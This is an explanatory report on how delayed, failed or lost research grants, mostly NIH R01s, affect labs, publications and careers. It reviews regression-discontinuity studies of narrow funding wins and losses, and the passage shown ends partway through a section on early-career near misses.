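# What happens to research after a grant lapses or a renewal narrowly fails

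## How research grants are renewed, delayed and lost

A research grant pays a team to work on one project for a fixed number of years. The team then has to compete for further funding, which may arrive late or not at all. Economists and funding agencies have studied how these delays and losses affect the work and the people doing it. Most of their data come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, which awarded $35.3 billion in grants in fiscal year 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The findings are also relevant to AI alignment, research meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, because some alignment projects run on short grants with gaps between them.

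Neither of the two main bodies of evidence isolates running projects that narrowly lose their renewal. The best-known study of people who scored just above or just below NIH's funding cutoff follows junior applicants. The studies of funding gaps follow running projects, but only those that NIH eventually renewed. The effect of a narrow loss on an established team therefore has to be inferred from related cases, so the differences between those cases are important.

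### One grant from application to renewal

NIH's standard research grant is the R01, which usually runs for four or five years. The principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the project, writes the application, but the award goes to the PI's university or institute. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) interviewed six PIs for *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, and all six said an R01 has few or no good substitutes.

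A panel of scientists reviews each application and discusses the more promising ones. Depending on career stage, between 52% and 69% of the people who sought a new R01 or similar grant in fiscal 2025 had at least one application discussed, according to *NIH Support for Early Stage Investigators in FYs 2024 and 2025* (NIH, 2026). *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026) explains that a discussed application receives an impact score, which averages the marks of all voting reviewers, and in many cases a percentile rank. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 10th percentile ranks in the best tenth.

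According to FASEB, a federation of biology societies, about half of NIH's institutes and centres used to turn these scores into funding decisions with a payline, a fixed cutoff score. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* lists fiscal 2024 paylines for standard R01s at the 10th percentile for some applicants and the 17th for others. Of the 1,224 competing grants the institute made that year, excluding small-business awards, 336 were exceptions to the payline. NIH (2025) announced that from January 2026 all its institutes would follow a common strategy that weighs review results together with health priorities, the workforce and the money available. This strategy ends paylines, so comparisons at the funding cutoff describe the older system.

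Even when an application succeeds at the first attempt, the first money typically arrives 8 to 20 months after the due date. After that, NIH has traditionally paid one year at a time. Berg, a former NIH institute director, compares this to a mortgage in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. When NIH approves a four-year grant, it pays the first year from the current budget and commits part of the next three budgets to the rest. About three-quarters of each year's grant money is therefore already committed when the year begins. The PI files a progress report every year, and NIH releases the next instalment without a new competition. Berg says 98–99% of these instalments go through.

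To continue past the end of the term, the PI has to submit a renewal application, which goes through review and competes for money again. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, a study of one institute's grant holders, defines a renewal as a request for another four to five years on a project that NIH has already funded for about that long. PIs typically apply one to two years before the current term ends, according to *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023). They want time to revise and resubmit if NIH turns down the first attempt, and *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* notes that NIH allows 37 months for a resubmission. However, PIs who apply early have fewer results to show.

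Most of the money goes on salaries. In the month one year before its grant expired, the median lab with a single R01 paid $13,900 to staff and $900 to suppliers. Tham and colleagues counted about 4,200 people in 600 such labs, of whom 21% were faculty, 31% were postdocs and graduate students, and 48% were technicians, staff scientists, undergraduates and others. Many labs have no second grant. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* (Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that a single research project grant supports 73% of early-career investigators and more than 60% of those in mid-career or later.

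### Four ways the money can stop

People use "losing a grant" for at least four different events.

- In a late renewal, the project wins its next term but the new money starts after the old money has ended. The main studies count a gap of more than 30 days.
- A near miss on a new application comes before the project has any NIH money. The proposal scores just short of the cutoff, and the PI drops the idea, tries again or finds other funds. There may be no team yet to lose.
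- In a failed renewal, NIH turns down a running project's application for another term. The grant ends on its planned date, and everyone whose salary came from it needs another source.
- In a termination, the funder cancels a grant before its agreed end date, as NIH did to many grants in 2025. The team loses money that it had already planned to spend.

A rejected renewal can later become a delayed one. If NIH rejects a renewal application and the PI's resubmission succeeds three months after the old grant ran out, NIH's database shows a renewed project with a gap, and a study of gaps will count it as a late renewal. Such studies therefore include some rejected applications, but only those that succeeded on resubmission. Two of these studies, one by Tham and one by Tham and colleagues, included only R01s that NIH renewed within the fiscal year in which they expired, which excludes projects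 still waiting at the end of September. Among the included R01s, for fiscal years 2005 to 2018, about 20% had a gap of more than 30 days, and the median length of those gaps was 88 days.

Gillen and colleagues use "funding gap" for a much longer period, at least one whole year in which a PI in a clinical department held no NIH award. They found that 2,870 of 5,408 PIs had such a gap between 2011 and 2021, and that the gaps typically lasted two to three years. The sample includes only PIs with NIH money in both 2011 and 2021, so it leaves out everyone whose funding stopped for good and probably understates how often PIs lose funding.

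"Renewal" can also mean a yearly instalment within a grant's term. Scott and Ross (2026) use the word this way in *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ*, and found that 3,672 NIH projects had waited 60 days or more for a renewal since 20 January 2025. Before 2025, fewer than 1,000 of about 50,000 instalments a year came that late. A late instalment can leave a lab short of cash just as a late competitive renewal does, but the PI has already won the competition and so has better grounds to expect the money. That expectation became less safe in 2025, when NIH terminated 39 grants after long waits of this kind.

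### Why renewals come late

NIH does not know on the first day of the fiscal year how much money it has or how every project ranks. If it did, Tham points out, it could renew each chosen project before the old grant ran out.

The US fiscal year begins on 1 October, but Congress has rarely passed the year's budget by then. It usually passes a temporary spending law instead, called a continuing resolution. Under such a law, NIH keeps paying existing grants, at first at a reduced rate, but may delay new awards and renewals until it knows its full budget. Tham and colleagues compared budget dates with grant start dates for fiscal years 1998 to 2018. New and renewed grants started later in years with a late budget, while grants in the middle of a term showed no such pattern.

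Without even a temporary funding law, the government shuts down. The shutdown of fiscal 1996 slowed NIH's paperwork and postponed review meetings. Another ran from 1 October to 11 November 2025. By the end of that November, NIH had committed roughly 5% of the grant money it had committed by the same point in the two previous years, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges report *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). NIH spent its whole grants budget by the end of the fiscal year, but this was little help to labs whose grants had expired in the autumn.

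Agencies also have reasons to delay awards. NIH reviews applications in three rounds a year, and a stronger project may arrive in the last one. An uncertain budget gives an agency another reason to save money as a precaution, and awards then bunch at the end of the year. In fiscal 2025, NIH made nearly 7,700 of its competitive awards in the final three months. Tham argues that agencies should weigh the harm of disrupting a running project against the gain in quality they hope to get by waiting, especially since their measures of quality are imperfect.

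Resubmission is the cause of gaps most closely tied to the project itself. Tham and colleagues estimate that, among R01s that NIH eventually renewed, each extra resubmission was associated with a 12-percentage-point higher chance of a gap. Projects with late renewals may therefore have looked weaker to reviewers from the start, and any comparison with projects renewed on time has to account for that difference. Review results can also vary widely for the same person. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* cites a researcher who reported applying for ten R01s in one year and winning none, then winning three in a row the next year as resubmissions.

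### How often renewals succeed

Tham and colleagues put the success rate of renewal applications at about 20% a year, which is too low. *Gender Differences in Research Project Grants and R01 Grants* (Chaudhary, Naveed and colleagues, 2021) tabulates NIH's own figures for 1998 to 2019, separately for women and men. Between 2005 and 2018, the years that Tham and colleagues studied, the success rate for renewals of R01-equivalent grants (the R01 and a few similar awards) ranged from 29% to 45%, compared with 14% to 23% for new applications. Twenty percent is a reasonable figure for new applications, or for both kinds together.

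| Applications | Fiscal year | New | Renewal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R01-equivalent, all of NIH (women–men) | 2013 | 14–15% | 29–34% | Chaudhary and colleagues |
| R01-equivalent, all of NIH (women–men) | 2019 | 20–19% | 42–43% | Chaudhary and colleagues |
| All research project grants, one institute | 2024 | 12% | 35% | National Cancer Institute |
| All research project grants, one institute | 2025 | 8% | 32% | National Cancer Institute |

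The National Cancer Institute funded 145 of 419 renewal applications in 2024 and 148 of 464 in 2025. Its rows in the table come from the institute's counts of applications and awards. These counts include small exploratory and small-business grants as well as R01s, so the rows are not a continuation of the NIH-wide series.

Grants have become harder to win since 2019. The success rate of R01-equivalents, counting new and renewal applications together, fell from 21.6% in fiscal 2023 to 18.7% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025. In 2025, applications rose by 12% and awards fell by 22%. The rate fell partly because NIH began to pay for many more grants in full at the start, including 743 R01s in fiscal 2025, up from 21 the year before, by Berg's count. Paying for a four-year grant this way uses money that could have started three others of the same size. The cancer institute warns that its 2025 figures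 can't be compared with earlier ones because of this change.

A PI whose renewal fails can also propose a new project, though new applications succeed less often than renewals. NIH calls investigators "at-risk" if they have held a substantial NIH award and will have no NIH funding the following year unless they win a competing award in the current year. In fiscal 2023, 27.0% of the at-risk investigators who applied for a new R01-equivalent grant got one. In 2025 the share was 16.9%, or 1,475 people out of 8,740. These rates are higher than rates per application because each person is counted once, even if they submit several applications.

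The success rate per application does not measure how many projects continue, because some PIs never apply for renewal and others need several attempts. NIGMS (2015), the NIH institute for general medical sciences, followed R01 projects it funded in fiscal years 2004 to 2007. By the end of fiscal 2014, 36% of new investigators' first R01s had been renewed at least once, compared with 46% of all projects led by established investigators. The established group did better because many of its projects had been renewed before; its rate on new projects was 30%. Most of the new investigators' first R01s ended after one term, and a study that counts every such ending as a failed renewal will group rejected PIs with those who had finished or moved on.

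### What the studies measure

Spending responds faster than other outcomes. Tham measured it monthly, using university records of what each lab paid staff and suppliers from its NIH grants. These records exclude the university's own money, so a lab that appears to spend almost nothing may still have some support from its department.

The simplest way to track staff is to check whether any grant still pays them, but someone who disappears from grant payrolls may have left the university or may be teaching there. Tham and colleagues linked lab members to US tax and employment records, which show whether each person later worked for a university, for another employer or for nobody in the United States. They call the last group "nonemployed". It includes people who moved abroad, whose number they estimated using the 2020 census.

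Studies use publications and citations as proxies for research output. A count of papers gives minor and major papers equal weight, so many studies also count how often later papers cite each one. Tham, for example, counts citations from the year of publication and the two years after it. Both measures are slow to reflect a loss of funding. A lab can lose a technician within weeks of a missed payment, but a paper that the technician would have helped write might not have appeared for years.

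Later grants and leaving research are both career outcomes, and leaving is the hardest outcome to define. Depending on the data, it can mean that a scientist stops publishing, stops holding NIH grants or no longer appears on a university payroll. Each definition counts some people as having left when they haven't. Gillen and colleagues note that a PI with no NIH award may have foundation funding, or may be a physician who chose to spend a few years treating patients.

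## Comparisons at the funding cutoff: effects on publications

Scientists who win grants publish more than scientists who don't, but some of that difference would exist without the grants. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) found that R01 winners published 2.6 more papers than losers in the five years after applying. Adjusting for review scores and for the institute and year of the application reduced the gap to 1.6 papers. Also adjusting for the applicants' backgrounds and their earlier papers and grants reduced it to 1.2.

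Adjustments like these can only remove differences that appear in the data. An applicant may already have a promising result that helps with both the grant and the papers, and no database records it. Regression discontinuity is a way around this problem.

### How the method works

When a funder ranks applications by score and pays for them in order until the money runs out, the top applicant is probably a stronger scientist than the bottom one. But the last applicant to get a grant and the first to miss out are probably much alike, since one harsher reviewer could have swapped them. If people just inside the cutoff later publish more than people just outside it, the grant is the likely reason.

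Too few applicants score right at the cutoff to compare, so researchers use a wider band of scores. They plot applicants' later papers against their scores, fit a smooth line on each side of the cutoff, and compare the two lines there. The slopes capture the tendency of better-scored applicants to publish more, and any jump between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect of landing on the winning side. A badly chosen line can produce a false jump or hide a real one, so researchers usually try several line shapes and band widths.

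If the cutoff is strict, everyone on the winning side gets a grant and nobody on the losing side does. The jump in papers is then the effect of the grant. Real cutoffs are seldom strict. Officials skip some well-scored applications and rescue some that missed, a few winners turn the money down, and many losers resubmit and win. Both sides then contain a mixture of funded and unfunded people, and the jump in papers understates what a grant does. Researchers correct for this by dividing by the jump in the chance of funding:

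effect of a grant = jump in papers ÷ jump in the chance of funding

In an invented example, applicants just inside the cutoff publish 15.0 papers on average and 85% of them are funded. Applicants just outside publish 14.2 papers and 15% of them are funded. The jump in papers is 0.8 and the jump in the chance of funding is 0.7, so the estimated effect is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.1 extra papers per grant. Economists call this method a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity.

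The division also magnifies chance differences between the two sides. If one side has an extra 0.2 papers by luck, dividing by 0.7 produces an error of about 0.3 papers per grant. Dividing by 0.16, the jump in Jacob and Lefgren's R01 data, produces an error of 1.25.

The estimated effect applies only to applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they landed. It is valid only if applicants just above and just below the cutoff were alike when they applied. Researchers can check this by running the same calculation on papers published before the application. The grant cannot have affected those papers, so a jump at the cutoff suggests that the two groups already differed.

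### One extra paper from an NIH grant

Jacob and Lefgren studied NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 for R01s and for postdoctoral fellowships, which pay scientists who recently finished their doctorates. They found each applicant's papers by last name and first initial. This works badly for common names (1,662 applicants were called Smith), so they kept only people whose last name belonged to ten or fewer NIH applicants. They also dropped applications too weak to receive a score. For R01s, they dropped an institute's applications from any year in which more than 10% of its decisions departed from score order. This left 54,742 R01 applications from 18,135 scientists, and 13,462 fellowship applications.

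NIH had no single cutoff in those years, so the economists worked out a cutoff for each group of competing applications. They ranked the applications by score and found the last one NIH would have funded if it had followed that order exactly.

For R01s, the comparison at the cutoff gives an estimate of 0.85 extra papers over five years, and the fully adjusted comparison gives 1.18. Jacob and Lefgren summarise this as about one extra paper from a grant that averaged $1.7 million. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in the same period, so the increase is roughly 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the cutoff estimate runs from 1.07 fewer papers to 2.77 more, or from a 7% loss to a 19% gain. The estimate of 38 extra citations, on a base of 485, is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

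The fellowships added a similar number of papers, but the proportional increase was much larger. The cutoff estimate is 0.86 extra papers, and unsuccessful applicants published only 4.6. The economists later published their work on the two awards separately, and the main results did not change. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) again reports about one additional publication from a fellowship, a 20% increase. A fellowship is often a young scientist's only research funding, so failing to get one can determine whether that person does research at all. In the working paper's adjusted comparison, fellows were 11% more likely than unsuccessful applicants to publish anything in the next five years. The equivalent estimate at the cutoff is 4%, which is too imprecise to confirm the difference.

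Fellowship winners and losers near the cutoff had similar publication records before they applied, but R01 winners and losers did not. R01 applicants who won because they scored just inside the cutoff had published 5.5 fewer papers in the previous ten years than similar applicants who lost, on a base of about 25, and had received about $300,000 less from NIH. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that their cutoff estimate is probably too low, because the winners started from a weaker position. They treat the adjusted figure of 1.18 as a likely upper limit, because it would be inflated if better scientists were still more likely to win after the adjustment.

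This failure is more serious than they suggest. Without controls for applicants' backgrounds and past output, the cutoff estimate is 2.3 *fewer* papers for winners, and the controls raise it by more than three papers. If applicants on either side of the cutoff were comparable, the controls would hardly change the estimate. The best support for a small effect is therefore the raw difference between R01 winners and losers, which was only 2.6 papers, or 18%, in the winners' favor. Unless NIH was choosing the less productive applicants, the true effect of winning was probably smaller than that.

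### Resubmissions and renewals

Jacob and Lefgren followed each proposal through its resubmissions and counted it as funded if NIH ever paid for it. In their results table, 48% of the R01 applications on the losing side of the cutoff were eventually funded. (They give the figure as 24% in the text, but 48% fits better with the 72% of all R01 applications in the sample that eventually succeeded.) Scoring just inside the cutoff raised the chance of eventual funding by only 16 percentage points. For fellowships, where resubmission was uncommon, the increase was 34 points.

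A PI who lost in one round, spent a year without the grant and then won therefore counts as funded. The estimate of one paper per grant compares people who got the money sooner or later with people who never got it for that project. Some of the unfunded group failed again on resubmission, and others never resubmitted. Jacob and Lefgren expect those who never resubmitted to gain relatively little from a grant, because some had money elsewhere and others had proposals with flaws that were hard to fix. They are unsure about those who failed again, because their projects may have been weaker but they may also have had more trouble finding other funds. Overall, they think the estimate is probably somewhat lower than the effect for everyone near the cutoff.

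The calculation also assumes that delay does no harm. If waiting a year reduced output, applicants just below the cutoff would publish less even if they eventually won, and the division would wrongly attribute that loss to those who never did. Multiplying the effect of 0.85 papers per grant by the 16-point jump in the chance of funding avoids this problem. The result, 0.14 papers, is roughly how much narrowly missing the cutoff in one round reduced an applicant's output over five years, including any harm from delay. That is about 1% of normal output, though the problems with the original estimate also affect this figure.

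Jacob and Lefgren's sample includes both new applications and renewals, which they do not report separately. Renewals must have been a large part of it. *Does peer review choose the best science?* covers 137,215 R01s funded between 1980 and 2008, of which 44% were renewals. At the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), 432 of the 789 R01s funded in fiscal 2006 were renewals, according to its *Scoring Analysis*.

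The average could therefore understate the loss for running projects. A PI whose only grant has ended may have to let people go, while an established scientist who fails to win an additional grant still has a working lab. Suppose renewals were 40% of the cases behind the estimate and people whose new applications failed lost no papers. An average loss of 0.85 papers would then mean a loss of about two papers for each failed renewal. The published results don't rule this out.

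Most of the applicants were established researchers. Their average age was 46, and 78% of the R01 applications came from people who had received NIH money in the previous five years. In the adjusted comparison, an R01 brought 78 extra citations to scientists under 45 and 15 to older ones, though the difference in papers was small. Wang, Jones and Wang later used a cutoff comparison to study junior applicants.

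### Do losers find other money?

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who lose a grant publish only slightly fewer papers because they find other support. If many funders are looking for the same good scientists, one of them will fund a project that NIH turns down. The researcher's university may also help, or a collaborator with a grant may cover more of the expenses. The estimate would then measure the value of an NIH grant over the next-best option, and we would learn little from it about what happens to researchers left with no money at all.

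They first tested this with grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), another large US funder of research. Winning an R01 reduced an applicant's later NSF funding by about $22,000, a little over 1% of the average R01. NSF is only one possible source of replacement funding, so the total could be larger, but this result gives the explanation little support.

Their second test used the acknowledgements in published papers. They drew a random sample of 500 researchers who had applied to NIH's three largest institutes and chose two papers by each, published three to five years after the application. They located 84% of these papers and recorded every grant mentioned. The papers listed an average of 2.45 sources of funding.

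| Share of papers that acknowledge | Unsuccessful applicants | Difference for winners |
|---|---|---|
| Any NIH funding | 57% | +18 points |
| Any funding from elsewhere | 60% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Any funding at all | 82% | +1 point (not significant) |

Jacob and Lefgren emphasise the last row. Papers by losers were just as likely as papers by winners to have some funding behind them, so researchers seem to have a kind of insurance against losing any one grant. But the middle row doesn't show the clear difference we would expect if losers had moved to other funders. The most striking figure is that 57% of the losers' papers had NIH money behind them anyway, possibly from another grant of their own, a successful resubmission or a co-author's grant.

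Acknowledgements are also a poor guide to abandoned projects, because an experiment that a lab drops for lack of money produces no paper. Unsuccessful applicants could have given up a good deal of work, and the papers they did publish would still list funders. Jacob and Lefgren point out that more than 80% of R01 applicants had at least two papers in those years, so their sample misses few scientists, but it may still miss many projects. They think a lost grant probably stops the more marginal projects, for which applicants cannot find a co-author with money.

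If scientists who lose funding keep publishing with help from co-authors, by joining their projects, they should have fewer papers as first author, the position that usually goes to the person who did most of the work. At the cutoff, winners had 0.6 more first-author papers than losers on a base of 2.7, or 22%, a larger proportional effect than for all papers. However, this estimate is only marginally significant, and the difference is 7% in the adjusted comparison, about the same as for all papers.

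The effect may also be small because an extra grant adds few papers to a lab that already has money. Winners received $649,000 more from NIH than losers in years six to ten after the application, so losers had not caught up in NIH funding by then. Jacob and Lefgren acknowledge that they cannot separate this explanation from the possibility that losers replaced the lost funding. Their evidence as a whole fits best with labs that had some support from other grants and collaborators, and less well with losers who fully replaced what they had lost. A PI with one grant and few funded collaborators would have less of this support, as would labs during cuts that hit everyone at once.

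### Results from other funders

Norway offers a test of the replacement explanation because the Research Council of Norway is the main funder in every field, so rejected applicants have few alternatives. In *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023) studied 13,474 graded applications to the council from 6,665 researchers, up to 2018. They counted papers published two to four years after each application. In their preferred analysis, a grant adds 5.1 articles on a base of 9.1 for unfunded applicants, a 57% increase. They suggest that this effect could be so much larger than the NIH figure because Norway has few other funders.

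The estimate falls to 1.2 articles and is no longer statistically significant when Adda and colleagues compare only people who applied in the same year. Comparisons across years can pick up other changes over time, such as in how many grants the council awarded or how much researchers published. Jacob and Lefgren accounted for the year of application throughout, so the lower Norwegian figure is the fairer comparison with theirs.

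| Award and period | Extra papers per grant | Base | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH R01, years 1–5 | 0.85 | 14.5 | 6% | −7% to 19% |
| NIH fellowship, years 1–5 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 19% | 1% to 36% |
| Norway, years 2–4, preferred analysis | 5.1 | 9.1 | 57% | 13% to 100% |
| Norway, years 2–4, same application year | 1.2 | 9.1 | 14% | −28% to 55% |

The intervals overlap so widely that the apparent conflict between the two countries' results mostly disappears. Norwegian grants may well have a larger effect than American ones, but these data can't establish that. The same caution applies to the differences between groups that Adda and colleagues report, which all come from the version without application years. In that version, a grant adds 8.5 articles in medicine and 1.2 in the social sciences. It adds 6.0 for researchers with at least ten years' experience and 3.5 for those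 with less. Jacob and Lefgren found the opposite pattern by age, with larger gains in citations for younger scientists.

Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, followed everyone who applied between 2007 and 2013 to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, for up to nine years. Among applicants ranked close to the cutoff, winning had no statistically significant effect on the number or quality of their publications. IZA, the research institute that issued the paper, reports benefits only for top-ranked winners in certain fields. Those winners ranked too far above the cutoff to be compared with similarly ranked applicants who lost. A null result at the cutoff therefore does not mean that the whole programme has no effect, at either the ERC or NIH.

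Adda and colleagues also summarise cutoff studies from several other countries. Chile's national science fund, FONDECYT, increased the number of papers its grantees published but not their quality. In a Dutch programme for applied research, open calls had no measurable effect, but calls on set themes raised publications. In Japan, grants to economists generally led to more papers and citations.

The largest effect was in the former Soviet Union, where an emergency programme gave grants to more than 28,000 scientists after the collapse. Ina Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled their publications and led some to stay in science who would otherwise have left. Those scientists had few alternatives, and together with the NIH fellowships, their case suggests that a grant helps most when people have little other money to live and work on. This interpretation is reasonable but uncertain,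 because the countries and programmes differ in many other ways.

Some studies compare winners and losers without using a cutoff, and their results are harder to interpret. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues used panel evaluations to adjust for the quality of 1,263 proposals to New Zealand's Marsden Fund. This adjustment works only if the evaluations capture whatever made the winners different from the losers.

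Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists*, found no difference in later papers or citations between winners and losers of these Russian grants in medicine. The grants were small, about $10,000 or $20,000 over two years, and only 46 of the 190 applicants won one, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Saygitov then combined these results with similar studies from other countries, covering ten competitions. Winners published 1.23 more papers over four to five years (interval 0.48 to 1.97). That is close to the NIH figure, but Saygitov attributes the difference to scientists who were already publishing heavily and whose output would have grown without a grant.

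### When agencies fund out of score order

In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (2020), a study of NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, the economists Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness argue that cutoff comparisons do not suit many science agencies because officials often use their discretion to fund applications over others that scored better. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, another study of postdoctoral fellowships, reports "significant limitations" in the method and recommends testing whether it is valid before using it.

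Institutes have commonly used discretion in funding R01s too. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences funded R01s in 2006 with percentiles as poor as 43. At the National Cancer Institute, 48% of the R01s funded in fiscal 2011 ranked beyond the 7th percentile, and NCI's *Awards of R01 and R21 Grants in FY 2011* describes a steady decline in awards as percentiles worsened. When the chance of funding falls gradually like this, there may be no jump to study.

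Jacob and Lefgren partly address this problem by using only the part of the funding decision that the score explains, so an official who funds a favourite application despite its low score does not bias the estimate. Such exceptions shrink the jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff and widen the confidence interval, but applicants on either side can still be alike. The method works as long as there is a real jump and the researchers know where it is.

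Adda and colleagues had to estimate the funding cutoffs in Norway because they did not know which panel had judged each application. For each programme and year, they set the cutoff so that 15% of the funded applications had grades below it, to allow for awards made out of grade order. Applicants just above the cutoff were 22 percentage points more likely to be funded than those just below it. Because the cutoff was based on funded applications, officials' choices helped determine where it went, and some applicants may be on the wrong side of it. Ginther and Heggeness's objection weakens the Norwegian result more than the others.

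It also weakens their own result for NIH fellowships. Of the applicants inside the cutoff, 26% got no fellowship or declined it, and 7% of those outside got one at the first attempt. Applicants on the two sides looked similar before the award, which is some reassurance. But the interval for the effect only just excludes zero, so a modest error in placing the cutoff could remove the finding.

Out-of-order funding is less of a problem for the R01 result, because Jacob and Lefgren left out the institutes and years where it was most common. In the remaining data, only 4% of applications inside the cutoff failed to win funding at once, and 8% of those outside it succeeded. The exclusions make the comparison cleaner but limit it to the parts of NIH that followed the scores closely. The resubmissions and the failed check on earlier papers are larger problems, and neither depends on whether officials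 followed the ranking.

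## Comparisons at the funding cutoff: early-career applicants who narrowly fail

Most of the R01 applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's study were established scientists, and many had other funding. Applicants for a first large grant usually have less to fall back on, and a rejection may determine whether they keep applying for grants at all. Studies of early-career applicants therefore track later funding and careers as well as papers.

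These studies also test the Matthew effect. The sociologist Robert Merton used this name in 1968 for the way early success brings scientists reputation and resources, which then help them succeed again. The effect is hard to demonstrate because a scientist who keeps winning grants may simply be better than the others. Comparisons at the funding cutoff help separate the two explanations.

### A growing funding gap in the Netherlands

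Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. Recent PhD graduates compete for a "Veni" grant of €250,000 and can later compete for a mid-career "Vidi" grant of up to €800,000. Every Veni winner has a better evaluation score than every loser, so the cutoff is much sharper than at NIH. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

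Of these narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. If small differences in ability explained this gap, similar gaps should have appeared elsewhere in the ranking, but no other neighbouring ranks differed significantly.

The gap in money grew over time. Bol and colleagues added up what each person later received from four large grant schemes, two Dutch and two run by the European Research Council. The narrow winners had received €40,000 more on average after four years and €180,000 more after eight. By then their total was over twice that of the near misses, not counting the Veni grant itself. The winners won more later grants than the near misses, but their grants were no larger. Between 10 and 16 years after the first competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses.

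Better research does not seem to explain the winners' later success. Paper and citation counts rose with an applicant's rank, both before and after the competition, but neither jumped at the cutoff.

Part of the explanation is that applicants who narrowly failed were less likely to apply again. Only 40% of them later applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Few of the near misses who did not apply had left academia or moved abroad, and Bol and colleagues conclude that most had decided not to compete.

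By a rough calculation from these percentages, the near misses' lower application rate accounts for between 30% and 50% of the gap in mid-career grants. Of those who applied, 25% of the near misses won (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 ÷ 59). If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, which would have closed 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied only as often as the near misses and kept their own success rate, about 18% of them would have won instead of 26%, which would have closed half of it.

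The rest comes from the winners' higher success rate once they applied. The near misses who tried again were a smaller and probably more determined group, so they might have been expected to do better than the winners. Bol and colleagues think reviewers gave the winners credit for their earlier award. They also point out that the first grant may have given winners the time and resources to write a better second proposal.

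### Near misses at NIH

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that a near miss drove some applicants out of the NIH system, but those who stayed published more highly cited work than the winners. The study covered R01 applications from 1990 to 2005, all for new projects, not renewals, by PIs who had first applied to NIH no more than three years earlier. Winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

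Review scores at the time ran from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). For each review panel and year, Wang and colleagues set the cutoff at the third-worst score that won funding, so only two funded applications per panel each year scored worse. They compared 561 narrow wins with 623 near misses, all within 5 points of the cutoff. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven characteristics, including earlier papers, citations and institutional reputation. The cutoff is still approximate, because NIH's institutes, not the panels, made the funding decisions.

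In the year after the decision, near misses were 11.2 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to be still active in the NIH system. A person counts as active if they applied for or received an NIH grant at some later point. In year seven the difference was 11.8 points. After correcting for the imperfect cutoff, Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 points.

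These people have not necessarily left science. The raw difference also shrank after year seven, perhaps because some winners dropped out once their first grants ended. But the comparison covers everyone who applied, which makes it more reliable than the results for those who stayed.

Among those who stayed, near misses and narrow winners published about the same number of papers over ten years, but the near misses' papers had more impact. Wang and colleagues call a paper a "hit" if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year, based on citations in the five years after publication.

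| Papers by PIs who stayed active | Near misses | Narrow wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hit papers, years 1–5 | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Citations per paper, years 1–5 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Citations per paper, years 6–10 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Papers later cited by a clinical trial, years 1–10 | 34.0% | 28.4% |

The near misses achieved this despite receiving $290,000 less from NIH than the winners in the first five years. Wang and colleagues found no sign that other funders made up the difference. In the next five years, the two groups received similar amounts from NIH. Jacob and Lefgren, by contrast, found that R01 winners still had much more NIH funding in years six to ten, possibly because their study also counted applicants who had given up.

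The statistical evidence for the higher impact is weaker than the highly significant differences in the table suggest, because the tests treat each paper as independent evidence even though papers by the same scientist tend to have similar impact. When hit papers are counted per person, the near misses who stayed had about 19% more, or roughly two more each over ten years, but this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.107). The regression discontinuity estimates, which are only just significant, suggest that a near miss raised the chance of a paper being a hit by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.041) and citations per paper by 34% (p = 0.046).

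Matching people to papers introduced further error. When Wang and colleagues checked their method against scientists' Google Scholar profiles, 85% of the papers it assigned to the scientists were correct, and it found 71% of their papers. The method relied on papers from a PI's NIH grants where there were any, so it may have worked differently for winners and losers. The main pattern still held under several changes to the matching rules.

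Among near misses, the gain in hit papers from those who stayed active and the loss from those who left may roughly cancel out. Suppose that 90 of every 100 narrow winners stayed active, compared with 78 of every 100 near misses. (The levels are invented, but the 12-point difference is about right.) If each remaining winner published 10 hit papers and each remaining near miss published 12, the totals would be 900 and 936. The two groups would then have produced about the same number of hit papers, even before counting papers by people who had left.

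### Did failure make them better?

Wang and colleagues considered two explanations for the near misses' success. Rejection may have driven out the weaker or less determined scientists, so those who remained looked better even though nobody had improved. Or failing may have taught the applicants something or made them work harder.

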